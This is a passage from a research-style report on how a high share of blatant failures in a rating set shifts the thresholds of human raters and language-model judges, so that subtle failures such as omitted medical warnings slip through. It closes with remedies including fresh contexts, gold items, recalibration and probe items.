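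Strain may affect raters in ways other than raising their threshold for flagging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, above all in conversations about distress or loss. Tired raters may also become worse at telling failures from acceptable text, so that they raise more false alarms and miss more failures. In Kern's experiment, models trained to predict offensive language scored worse when tested on labels from annotators' second pass through the tweets than on labels from the first, and the researchers suggest that tired annotators may have labelled less accurately. Strain would clearly look like contrast only if it dulled raters' reactions, so that everything started to seem less shocking.

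Reading web pages about a search topic is seldom distressing, so the document studies show that thresholds can shift without much strain. When raters judge harmful AI outputs, strain and comparison with worse answers could both shift thresholds at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as one measure, the share of sensitive requests in a rater's recent work, but this wouldn't separate the two causes, since sensitive requests may also produce the worst answers. They acknowledge a similar problem with their prediction about long exposure, since testing it would need a design that separates exposure from changes in the task.

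An experiment could separate them by making the earlier items obvious without making them upsetting, or the reverse:

| Items before the subtle failures | If contrast is the cause | If dulled reaction is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blatant but harmless errors, such as absurd arithmetic | Raters pass more subtle failures | No change |
| Upsetting requests with sound answers | No change, or fewer passed | Raters pass more subtle failures |
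| Upsetting failures, then a long break | Some of the shift may remain | Most of the shift disappears |

The comparison after a break is the least reliable of these because, unlike the first two, it depends on how quickly each effect fades. Wolfe found that a threshold learned with feedback survived breaks of hours or days, and some people may need more than a night to recover from disturbing material. The comparison with sound answers to upsetting requests would need particular care, because a rater upset by a question about abuse might judge even a good answer harshly. To check for this, the experimenter could use missing warnings in ordinary medical answers as the subtle failures, and count how often raters flag sound medical answers placed among them.

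## Whether language models used as judges shift in the same way

Outputs that a model judge has already rated can change its next verdict, even though the model does not get tired or retain anything from previous jobs. A language model calculates each word of its answer from its context, which is all the text in the current conversation, including the instructions, the earlier items and its own earlier answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the calculation at each position can use every earlier position but no later one. If ten overdose answers come before the silent answer, the input to the verdict on the silent answer includes them.

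Developers can have a language model judge rate each output in a new conversation, rate many outputs in one conversation, or score a whole batch listed in a single prompt. The last two options are cheaper because the developer sends the instructions only once. In the first, the judge receives only one output at a time, so it cannot compare that output with the rest of the set.

A language model judging a batch has every output in its context before it writes the first score, so the last output can affect the first one's score. When people rate items one at a time and can't go back, earlier items can affect later scores but not the reverse.

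### Documents scored in one batch

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* tests whether models show threshold priming, the human tendency to score documents lower after highly relevant ones. The test used ten search topics and passages that human assessors had already graded from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each batch ended with four or eight grade 2 passages. The same grade 2 passages appeared in two batches, once after grade 3 passages and once after grade 0 passages. The judge received each batch in a single prompt that explained the four grades.

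The table shows the average scores of the grade 2 passages over the ten topics, with 20 trials per topic.

| Model | After four of grade 3 | After four of grade 0 | After eight of grade 3 | After eight of grade 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

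This is a contrast effect in every case but one. If highly relevant passages stand in for obvious failures, these judges rated the milder failures as less severe when the batch also contained obvious ones. The exception, LLaMa2-70B with the longer batches, is weak evidence of the opposite effect (p = 0.049).

The shift was large enough to change verdicts on some topics. GPT-3.5 gave the grade 2 passages on the length of a flea's life cycle an average score of 0.61 when they followed eight highly relevant passages and 1.84 when they followed eight irrelevant ones. On Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o's scores shifted slightly in the opposite direction at two of the three batch sizes.

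Even so, the judges mostly kept to the written grades. In a batch of four grade 3 and four grade 2 passages, the grade 2 passages are the least relevant, and range-frequency theory with equal weights predicts a score of 0.32 for them. When they follow four irrelevant passages, they are the most relevant, and the theory predicts 2.68. GPT-4o's scores for the grade 2 passages differed by 0.59 between the two cases, a quarter of the predicted gap.

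The researchers did not score the same passages in a fresh context, so the irrelevant passages may have caused part of the difference, as in the study of human reviewers. Repetition among the relevant passages could also have contributed.

### Verdicts in one conversation

A larger experiment in 2026 did include a fresh-context baseline. It tested 12 models from five providers in 84,088 calls, each requesting one verdict. The models judged, yes or no, whether code was ready for production, an online comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each task had 21 test items, some clearly good, some clearly bad and some ambiguous.

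The models judged every item both in a fresh context and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items with their verdicts. The history contained mostly rejections, mostly approvals or equal numbers of both. The researcher supplied these verdicts, and they were correct, so a history of mostly rejections was also a history of mostly bad items. For most models, the researcher ran each combination ten times.

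In 15.3% of the combinations, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave in a fresh context. Items that a model had answered inconsistently in a fresh context shifted about 2.4 times as much, in standardised terms, as items it had always answered the same way. Clearly bad items hardly shifted. A model judge could therefore flag every overdose answer in any context and still be unreliable on the silent answer.

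The shift was about half as large in GPT-5.2 as in the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. It was somewhat smaller in Claude Opus 4.6 than in Claude Haiku 4.5. All four are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may shift less.

About 7% of the responses contained no clear yes or no. Counting all of them against the main result would almost eliminate the average shift, but they are unlikely to have all gone that way.

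### Towards the history or away from it

The published numbers suggest that answers moved away from the prevailing verdict, which would mean that a run of obvious failures makes a model judge flag fewer of the subtle ones. The researcher instead concludes that answers moved towards the prevailing verdict (assimilation), in which case the judge would flag more of them.

The experiment's bias score measures how much more often a model gives the most common answer in its history than it does in a fresh context. After mostly approvals, the average score was +4.9 percentage points. After mostly rejections, it was −10.7, which by this definition means that the models rejected items less often. The researcher, however, interprets the negative score as a move towards rejection.

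Some individual results fit the definition but contradict the conclusion. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the test comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" ten times out of ten. After ten turns of mostly rejections, it approved the comment ten times out of ten, which the researcher scored as −1.00. On the code items, the same model's average probability for "yes" was 0.13 in a fresh context and rose after both kinds of lopsided history.

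The average score after a balanced history was −9.7 points. For GPT-4.1 Nano on the code items, the score was −30. This must be a fall in rejections, because the model approved only about 13% of the time to begin with, so its approvals could not have fallen by 30 points. If negative scores mean the same for the other models, approvals rose by roughly 11 points after mostly rejections, 10 after a balanced history and 5 after mostly approvals.

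A contrast effect would produce that order, since the models approved most after seeing the most bad items. But the balanced history had nearly the same effect as the one full of rejections, so most of the change came from having any rated items in the context. The overall average of about −5 points combines all three kinds of history and doesn't measure a pull in either direction.

One possible explanation is that the models learned the researcher's threshold from the history. The history includes correct verdicts on earlier items, which resemble the answer feedback given to people. A model that has seen abusive comments rejected may infer that a merely rude one is acceptable. Histories of trivia questions had much less effect, with scores of −5 instead of −30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −18 instead of −45 for Llama 3.2 3B.

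Laubrock also found that models can learn to judge better from labelled examples. He asked small models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, and showed them correctly labelled texts before each question. With 16 examples, the models were reliably better at telling human and AI short chat messages apart in 8 of 11 tests, but two examples hardly helped.

On this account, the judge's verdicts should depend on which examples it sees. If every rejected example is an overdose answer, the examples show that overdoses fail but not that a missing warning does. Including a rejected answer that omits the warning would provide that evidence. The 12-model experiment didn't test this because it didn't compare histories of severe failures with histories of mild ones.

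### Length, position and order

Five earlier items changed the answers as much as fifty did. The researcher thinks this is because a model detects the prevailing verdict within a few turns, and further turns of the same kind have no added effect. A follow-up with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B used 50-turn histories with five lopsided turns and 45 balanced ones. Average scores on the code items were −36 points when the lopsided turns came at the start, −39 when they came at the end and −38 when they were spread throughout.

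A balanced 50-turn history gave the same two models an average of about −38 points on the same items. The five lopsided turns added nothing measurable to the effect of the balanced ones, and moving them could not have made a difference. The similarity of those three numbers therefore leaves open whether an overdose answer affects model judges more when it comes immediately before the silent answer.

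The researcher also had three small models rate all 21 items of one kind in a single conversation, with their own answers left in the context. In the fixed order, the clearly good items came first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of rejections rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. The clearly bad items began at about that position, and a judge with no memory would have rejected them too, so the rise does not show that earlier rejections caused later ones.

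When good and bad items alternated, the rejection rate no longer rose with position, which would also happen if context had no effect. But the average score was −11.6 points in this interleaved order, compared with −1.5 in the fixed order, so interleaving moved the judges further from their fresh-context verdicts on average. Opposite shifts on different items could have cancelled out in the fixed order, however. Balanced histories also had a large effect, so these results give little support for balancing the items instead of using fresh contexts.

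### Differences between the two experiments

If the 12-model experiment did find assimilation, several differences from the batch experiment could explain why. One is that the judges gave yes-or-no answers in one experiment and grades in the other. But when people judged tones, it was the two-way answers that showed contrast.

The source of the earlier verdicts is a more promising explanation. In the batch experiment, a judge saw only the scores it had just written. In the main part of the 12-model experiment, it saw up to 50 explicit verdicts supplied by someone else. In Wilson's model of human judgement, past answers make people more likely to repeat them. A long list of identical verdicts could strengthen this tendency in a language model, since much of what these models learn is to continue patterns in text.

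The models also came from different generations. Larger models generally shifted less in the 2026 experiment, but GPT-4o shifted more than GPT-3.5 in the batches, so more capable judges don't reliably shift less. Having one model rate the same outputs in both formats, with and without the earlier verdicts, would show which difference matters.

Unlike a person, a model judge can rate the silent answer thousands of times without remembering it. An experimenter could place it after ten overdose answers in some conversations and after ten milder failures in others, with "flag" as the verdict on every earlier answer. Any difference in how the judge rates the silent answer would then come from the severity of the earlier failures, not from repeating a verdict.

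### Telling the judge how common failures are

A developer can also change a judge's threshold without showing it any other outputs. Laubrock told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in a study came from an AI, then asked about one text at a time. If AI-written texts stand for failures, the stated percentage is the share of failures. He tested six small open-weight models, each before and after post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

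He measured each judgement by how much more likely the model was to answer "AI" than "human". This measure can show how well a model separates the two kinds of text even when it gives every text the same verdict, as it often did here.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the measured threshold could not move. Across all 72, the threshold (c) changed by 1.19 on average. Sensitivity (d′) changed much less, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. Signal detection theory therefore describes these judges reasonably well, although d′ was not perfectly constant.

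The theory also specifies how large the shift should be. When the share of AI-written texts rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a text is AI-written rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal observer should multiply the odds for every text by 16. A text with no useful clues would go from a 20% to an 80% chance of being AI-written.

Before post-training, the models typically multiplied the odds by 1.2 to 4, which is too little. After post-training, five of the six multiplied them by too much, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000. Wording also had a large effect. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the factor fell from about 42,000 to 270 when the sentence named the share of human texts first. Post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general, so these factors exaggerate how much more weight the models gave to the stated share than to the text itself.

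A prompt that describes an evaluation set as the result of red-teaming, with mostly harmful outputs, could make a judge flag outputs far too readily, even in a fresh context. This shift is the opposite of a contrast effect. If the prompt says failures are rare, the same judge may pass an answer that fails silently. Developers who compare two sets should therefore describe both in the same way or leave out the share of failures.

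These models were poor judges of authorship, and some rated human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Larger models that judge harm may respond more sensibly when told what share of the items are harmful.

### A small network trained on a changing mix

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a neural network widens a category when examples of it become rare, as people often do when they get no feedback. They used a tiny network of an older type with a short-term memory, which learned from numbers between 0 and 1 instead of text. High and low numbers were equally common in the first 500, but only 10% of later numbers came from the upper half. The network learned from the correct labels, then sorted new numbers without feedback.

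When high numbers were rare, the network identified only 61% of the items labelled high, but almost all the items it classified as high were correct. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that it favoured the common category, the opposite of the human shift. Systems that learn to minimise errors generally favour the common category, for the same reason that the best threshold rises when failures are rare.

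A simpler explanation is that the network's boundary may not have moved at all, since it called about 99 of 999 numbers high and about 100 should have come from the upper half. The labels near the midpoint appear to have been partly random, which would put some "high" labels on low numbers that no fixed boundary could catch. Whether or not the boundary moved, the network did not show the human effect. But this is little evidence of how a language model would judge a set of outputs in its context, where the mix can change its answers without further training.

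### What a fresh context leaves in place

Rating each output in its own conversation prevents the other outputs from influencing the verdict. If that costs too much, developers can use separate conversations only for outputs with uncertain verdicts, since those verdicts shift most. They could find these outputs by collecting several verdicts on each one or by comparing the probabilities of "flag" and "pass".

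Even in a fresh context, a judge still sees both outputs in a preference pair, or both the obvious and the subtle flaw in a single answer. A fresh context also can't remove a threshold that the judge learned in training. In another experiment, Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The resulting models judged newspaper articles and textbook summaries better, but they ranked chat messages the wrong way round. If a small set of labels can have that much effect, a judge trained on human ratings from sets full of obvious failures may learn the raters' raised threshold and apply it in every new conversation.

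Judging each output alone does not make a model good at finding subtle failures either. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models one text and one criterion at a time. On a dataset of sensitive social media posts, GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the texts with offensive wording, 38% of those with harmful intent and 20% of those with usable instructions for causing harm. Another model's scores determined which texts belonged in each group, so the percentages are approximate. A judge like this could miss the silent answer, which contains no alarming words, even if it had never seen an overdose answer.

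## Choosing items and correcting ratings to limit the shift

The simplest way to keep obvious failures from affecting the ratings of subtle ones is to rate them separately. In a first pass, a program, a model judge or a quick reader removes the outputs that almost anyone would flag, and other raters then judge the rest. The first pass takes little time because rejecting an obvious failure takes only seconds.

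Research on visual search gives some support for this, though reading for omissions may not work the same way. According to *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, people who look for two kinds of target at once are often slower and less accurate than people who look for each kind separately. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each observer looked for a different type.

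The two passes probably need different raters. In *Specificity in contrast effects*, people judged whether vocabulary definitions or handwriting samples came from patients with schizophrenia. Those who began with highly disturbed samples showed a marked contrast effect when they judged more material of the same kind, but a much smaller one when they judged the other kind. A rater who has just removed overdose answers could more safely move on to rating replies about tax law than to rating silent answers.

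The first pass also has to be thorough, because range-frequency theory predicts that a single overdose answer left in a long rating job will have most of the effect of a dozen.

Removing the obvious failures can also make raters miss more of the subtle ones, because it lowers the share of failures in the set. In the earlier set of 50 sound outputs, 10 silent answers and 40 overdose answers, removing the overdose answers raises the share of silent answers that pass at the best threshold from 77% to 87%.

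One solution is to add silent answers whose flaws the organiser already knows to the second pass. Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, suggest rebalancing imbalanced sets this way and also using the added items to check the raters. With 40 extra silent answers, the best threshold falls to 0.5 and only 31% of the silent answers pass. This requires 40 more ratings and raises the number of false alarms among the 50 sound outputs from 1 to about 15, so someone has to recheck what the rater flags.

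Raters who get no feedback and don't know the mix may make the opposite error and flag acceptable answers. When outrageous research proposals became rare, Levari's ethics reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Raters who no longer see overdose answers could likewise begin to flag sound answers for clumsy wording. Range-frequency theory also predicts this shift. In the earlier set of five outputs with flaws of severity 1 to 5, the flaw of severity 2 gets a rating of 2.50. If the first pass removes the outputs of severity 4 and 5, that rating rises to 4.00, and a trivial blemish now counts as a failure. Any mix of items affects the ratings, and removing blatant failures may replace misses with false alarms.

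### Batches, order and graded examples

Organisers who keep the obvious failures can at least hold the mix constant across batches. If raters judge a well-protected model and a poorly protected one in separate batches, the second model's subtle failures appear among obvious ones, such as overdose answers, and raters may judge them too leniently. Shuffling both models' outputs together means raters apply the same threshold to both, and nobody has to know in advance which outputs are bad. That threshold may still be too high. Comparisons with last year's results also remain unreliable if last year's mix was different.

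Keeping the severity mix constant across many batches takes more work. The organiser needs a rough estimate of each output's severity, perhaps from a classifier, and can then assign the same number of outputs from each severity level to every batch.

Another option is to add examples of intermediate severity between the sound outputs and the blatant failures. This makes the jumps from one item to the next smaller, which should weaken sequence effects, but the effect on ratings depends on how severe the added examples are. In the worked example with one output of severity 10, the flaw of severity 3 is rated 2.87. Adding outputs of severity 6, 7, 8 and 9 lowers that rating to 2.33, because more items now rank above the flaw. Adding four outputs with flaws between 1 and 3 instead raises it to 3.67. The useful additions are therefore mild flaws, such as an answer that gives the right warning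 in a confusing place. Levari cancelled a shift in colour judgements by adjusting the range, so tuning a set like this can work in principle.

Interleaving spreads the obvious failures through the job so that raters never see a long run of them. Qarout and colleagues had crowd workers judge the relevance of 30 documents to one search topic, varying the order and using 20 workers for each. When only 3 of the 30 documents were relevant, precision (the share of documents marked relevant that really were) depended on the order (p = 0.007), and was highest when the relevant documents came first and lowest when they came last. Workers who saw the 27 irrelevant documents first wrongly marked many of them as relevant and then recognised few of the relevant ones. When half of the documents were relevant, order made no significant difference.

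This is weak evidence that order matters less in a balanced set. The study had one topic, three relevant documents and no checks for careless workers, and accuracy and recall did not differ significantly even in the unbalanced sets. Interleaving can't change the range of a set or the rank of its items, and it did not clearly help the model judges in the 12-model experiment. An organiser who controls the order can also follow each overdose answer with an item on another subject, so that the next output of interest doesn't come right after it.

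Asking raters to compare items avoids the threshold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. They no longer missed more targets when targets were rare, but the effect came back when other researchers added a second question asking whether the chosen item was a target. Pairing answers that omit the warning with sound ones could likewise show that raters notice the omission, and such pairs are far more informative than pairs with an overdose answer. But finding out whether the worse answer fails requires asking for a verdict, which brings the threshold back.

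### Examples and training for raters

Warnings and a small prize did not stop the shift in Levari's dot experiments, so raters probably need something more concrete, such as anchor examples, which are outputs shown with the correct verdict and the reasons for it. For the medicine rater, the organiser could show the answer that leaves out the bleeding risk, mark it as a failure, and explain that an answer about ibuprofen has to mention this risk when the person takes warfarin. The organiser could also place a sound answer next to it to show what was missing.

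Including an overdose answer among the anchors should make later ones less disruptive, since raters who have already seen an extreme case should shift less when they see another. But they may see milder flaws as minor from the start, so the anchors also have to show that an answer missing a warning fails.

Written descriptions of each rating level may not be enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* reports that a list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some of the dog handlers who used it, and recommends discussing examples of each level. Frame-of-reference training is based on this idea. *Teaching raters to see* describes it as training in which raters compare examples of different quality, practise rating, get feedback on their scores and discuss their reasons. A related method contrasts adjacent levels, which for AI outputs would mean showing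 a barely acceptable answer beside one that just fails.

The measured benefits of rater training are uneven. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites a meta-analysis in which training people to observe behaviour more closely improved the accuracy of their ratings by 0.77 standard deviations, though few studies had tested this kind of training and one gave inconclusive results. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes 44 surgeons who received either a long or a short frame-of-reference session. Their ratings matched an expert consensus 88% of the time after the long session and 80% after the short one, a difference that could be due to chance.

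In another experiment, summarised in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, 21 physicians scored videos of 242 medical students. Some had attended a 90-minute workshop in which they scored four performances and discussed them. The workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy, but the trained physicians were stricter, so training can move raters' threshold without making them better at telling good from bad. This might offset a shift caused by obvious failures, but only if someone measures how far the threshold has moved.

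*Guidelines* on observing trainees points out that very weak performances are easy to identify and that the difficulty is in judging borderline ones. Raters trained mainly on blatant failures would therefore spend most of their training on cases they already get right.

Using a finer response scale takes less effort than training raters. Parducci and Wedell found smaller context effects with nine categories than with three. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, simulated raters using scales of 2 to 100 points. Agreement rose steadily up to seven points and hardly at all after that. A seven-point scale therefore provides most of the gain in agreement, although higher agreement does not necessarily mean more accurate ratings.

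### What gold items teach

Raters keep learning during the job if they get feedback on their answers to gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that, for tasks such as estimating prices, the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or 20 for 400 labels. If the pool of gold items is small, raters start to recognise the repeats.

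The correct answers to the gold items influence how raters judge the other items. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had crowd workers sort an online shop's search results into four categories. About 83% of the results were "Not Matching", such as an iPhone case for someone who had searched for an iPhone. Le and colleagues randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the job, in which between 8% and 84% of the gold items were "Not Matching". Workers first had to pass a training round of 20 gold items, then saw five more for every 20 ordinary ones. When they got a gold item wrong, they saw the right answer and the reason for it.

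Individual workers were most accurate (79.0%) when the gold items had roughly the same mix of answers as the real ones, and least accurate (69.0%) when only 8% of the gold items were "Not Matching". But majority votes were most accurate when the gold answers were evenly mixed (87.67%, compared with 85% for the matching mix). Le and colleagues suggest that workers learn to favour the common answer and then overlook exceptions. This bias helps an individual's score, but a majority vote cannot correct errors that most workers share.

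The advantage of the even mix is uncertain. A worker who always answered "Not Matching" would have scored 82.67%, higher than the average worker in any version. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 600 results. If the set was that size, the gap between the two votes is about 16 results, which could be due to chance. Only 116 workers passed the training, with 17 to 37 in each version.

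Becker and colleagues tested whether gold items help raters find failures that the gold items don't resemble. They call these items probe trials, but they count as gold items here because people saw the right answer afterwards. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of the ordinary displays. Scattering 50 gold displays among 250 ordinary ones raised the share of Ts that people found in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

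In the next experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the gold displays contained a T, people found more Ts in the ordinary displays but not more Os. The benefit for each letter grew with its share of the gold displays. Eye-tracking in a third experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes similar to the letter that the gold displays usually contained. The more similar a gold item is to the failures that raters miss, the more it should help. Overdose answers are therefore poor gold items when the hard part is finding missing warnings, and they would also inflate raters' scores.

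A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making the letter seem more common, not from the feedback. If so, unlabelled silent answers might help almost as much as marked ones. However, people looking for a known letter know exactly what counts as a target, and raters of medical advice often don't.

Feedback can also make raters report targets too readily. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only short bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography task in which the experimenters exaggerated people's misses. People then reported cancers too readily, even though cancers were rare.

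### Blood cells labelled with two mixes of gold items

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping and colleagues tested the mix of gold items in contests on DiagnosUs, a commercial app where people compete to label medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which are cancerous. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The remaining third were gold items, and participants won prizes of up to $30 based on their answers to them.

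Blasts made up 20% of the gold items for about half of the participants and 50% for the others. Within each half, some people answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. Everyone in the analysis had judged at least 200 images. Increasing blasts to 50% of the gold items raised the share of blasts in the whole contest only from 20% to 30%, but it changed most of what people learned from feedback.

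On the images without feedback, people with the 20% gold mix missed 35 to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the other cells. With the 50% mix, they missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more of the other cells, so the two error rates were much closer together. This happened with both ways of answering.

The experiment varied how common blasts were but not how obvious they were. Epping and colleagues divided the images at random, so the gold blasts were about as hard to recognise as the others. The result supports adding known failures of the kind raters tend to miss, but not adding overdose answers, which raters would flag correctly without learning anything about their misses.

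### Recalibrating probabilities

Gold items also show whether a rater's probabilities are systematically too low, and a formula can then correct them:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here p is the probability that the rater gave, and f is the corrected one. ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. The constant β raises or lowers all the judgements, and α moves them away from 50% if it is above 1 or towards it if it is below 1. A program finds the values of α and β that best fit the known answers. For example, with invented values of 1 for α and 1.5 for β, a probability of 30% becomes 66%, so an item that the rater passed is now flagged.

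Epping and colleagues first corrected each person's probabilities separately. They then averaged the corrected probabilities of nine people for each image and applied the formula again to the averages. These are the results for people with the 20% gold mix, counting anything above 50% as a flag:

| Labels | Blasts missed | Other cells flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
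| One person, recalibrated | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated one by one | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated again after averaging | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each person's ratings separately made the misses much worse. Epping and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of gold items each person saw. Someone who judged 200 images would have seen about 67 gold items, including 13 blasts, which is very little data for fitting two constants.

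But the correction also did roughly what it should for a single uncertain person. The error rates in the first row imply a d′ of about 1.5. With that sensitivity and 20% blasts, the threshold that minimizes mistakes would give 58% misses and 5% false alarms, almost exactly the result in the second row. Total mistakes fell from about 17 or 18 per 100 images to 14, but most of the blasts were missed, which few hospitals would accept.

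Nine people together have better evidence than one, but if each gives a cautious estimate, their average will be too cautious. In one set of averaged labels, about three quarters of the images averaging between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction moved many of these above 50% and added few false alarms.

If α is positive, the formula keeps the images in the same order, so correcting the averages has the same effect as moving the cutoff. The correction therefore needs scores or probabilities, not single yes-or-no verdicts. Even without correction, the averaged probabilities missed far fewer blasts than the averaged yes-or-no answers.

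For AI outputs, the gold failures have to resemble the subtle ones. If they were all overdose answers, raters would give them probabilities near 100%, and the fitted constants would not correct the 30% that the same raters give to silent answers. The share of failures in the gold set also matters. If half of the gold items are failures but only a fifth of the real outputs are, the fitted β will be too high by about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4), and the analyst must subtract that amount.

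Epping and colleagues also trained neural networks on the labels and scored them on other images against the true answers. With the 20% gold mix, the pooled yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the blasts, and networks trained on them missed 24%. Networks trained on labels that had been through both corrections missed the fewest in that condition. Networks trained on labels from people with the 50% mix had more even error rates. So a raised threshold in the labels largely carries over to networks trained on them. The networks' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels in every case, so a developer who needs reliable probabilities would have to correct the trained network too.

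### Why more raters may not help

Organisers often collect several verdicts on each output and take the majority. This works if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If each rater independently passes a failure with probability p, a majority of three passes it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When obvious failures replaced most of the subtle ones in the earlier example, the best threshold let 77% of the silent answers pass. For p = 0.77, the formula gives 0.87, and the equivalent calculation for seven raters gives 0.95.

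| One rater passes the failure | Majority of three passes it | Majority of seven passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% |

Epping and colleagues found this reversal in older data from students who sorted blood cells without feedback. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and majority votes by groups of seven missed even more. When blasts were more common, majority votes missed fewer than individuals did.

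A developer could instead flag an output if any rater flags it. If each rater has a probability p of 0.77 of passing a silent answer, three raters would pass 46% of the silent answers and seven would pass 16%. But if each rater wrongly flags 4% of the sound outputs, as in the same example, three raters would flag 12% of them and seven would flag 25%. Sending only the outputs with split verdicts to an expert limits the extra work.

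All of these figures assume that raters err independently. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but miss more of the hard ones consistently. If the same is true of omissions, extra raters will catch fewer missing warnings than the calculation suggests, because all the raters will overlook some of the same ones. Drawing people's attention to targets they would otherwise overlook reduced some of these consistent errors, so a checklist item about drug interactions might help more than a fourth rater.

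A second reader can still be worth adding. In a laboratory mammography task, pairs missed fewer cancers than people working alone, though Becker and colleagues note that other experiments on rare targets found no such benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials, which are known cases mixed into the work, were no better than having two people screen each image.

### Checking for drift with probe items

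Airports already run a continuous check of this kind. Becker and colleagues describe a system that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have spotted one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. The system shows how often a screener misses the projected threats, but hits alone don't show whether those misses come from a higher threshold for reporting a threat or from lower sensitivity.

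A check on raters of AI outputs therefore needs both subtle failures and sound outputs that look similar as probe items. Experts should decide the correct verdicts before the job starts, without reading the rest of the set, so that the obvious failures don't shift their own standard. The organiser then places the probes in batches with and without overdose answers. No rater should see the same probe twice or get feedback on it. Epping and colleagues similarly recommend separating the items used to measure raters from those used to teach them, since the best mix for teaching may differ from the mix in production.

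Suppose that raters in each kind of batch give 200 verdicts on subtle probes and 200 on sound ones, and that the second kind of batch also contains overdose answers, on which they give 400 verdicts. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Batches without overdose answers | Batches with overdose answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtle probes passed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |
| Overdose answers passed | – | 4 of 400 (1%) |
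| All failures passed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 108 of 600 (18%) |
| Sound probes flagged | 22 of 200 (11%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Threshold (c) | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.48 | 1.50 |

Separate miss rates for each level of severity show that raters passed more of the subtle failures, even though the miss rate over all failures fell from 40% to 18%. The overall rate alone would suggest a large improvement. False alarms on the sound probes also fell. By the formulas, the change came from the threshold, which rose by 0.32, while d′ hardly moved.

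Chance alone would rarely produce a shift this large. The standard error of the difference in c is about 0.11, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.53. The difference in d′ is much less certain, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.46, so the data don't rule out a moderate loss of sensitivity. Both intervals treat the 200 verdicts as independent. With only 20 raters and 20 probes of each kind, they should be wider, and an analyst would need a model that allows for differences between raters and between probes.

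The alternative measure d_a, with s at 0.5, falls from 1.10 to 0.92 here, a drop that could also be due to chance. If raters flag none of the sound probes, neither c nor d′ has a finite value. Sterchi and colleagues handled such cases with the log-linear rule, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

The next step depends on whether c or d′ has changed. If c has risen and d′ is stable, the organiser can lower the cutoff on the harm scale, recalibrate the probabilities or show the raters more anchor examples of silent answers. If d′ has fallen, moving the cutoff will only exchange misses for false alarms, so shorter sessions or a checklist are more promising. With a model judge, the organiser can run the same probes in fresh contexts and in the usual batches, and stop batching if the verdicts differ.
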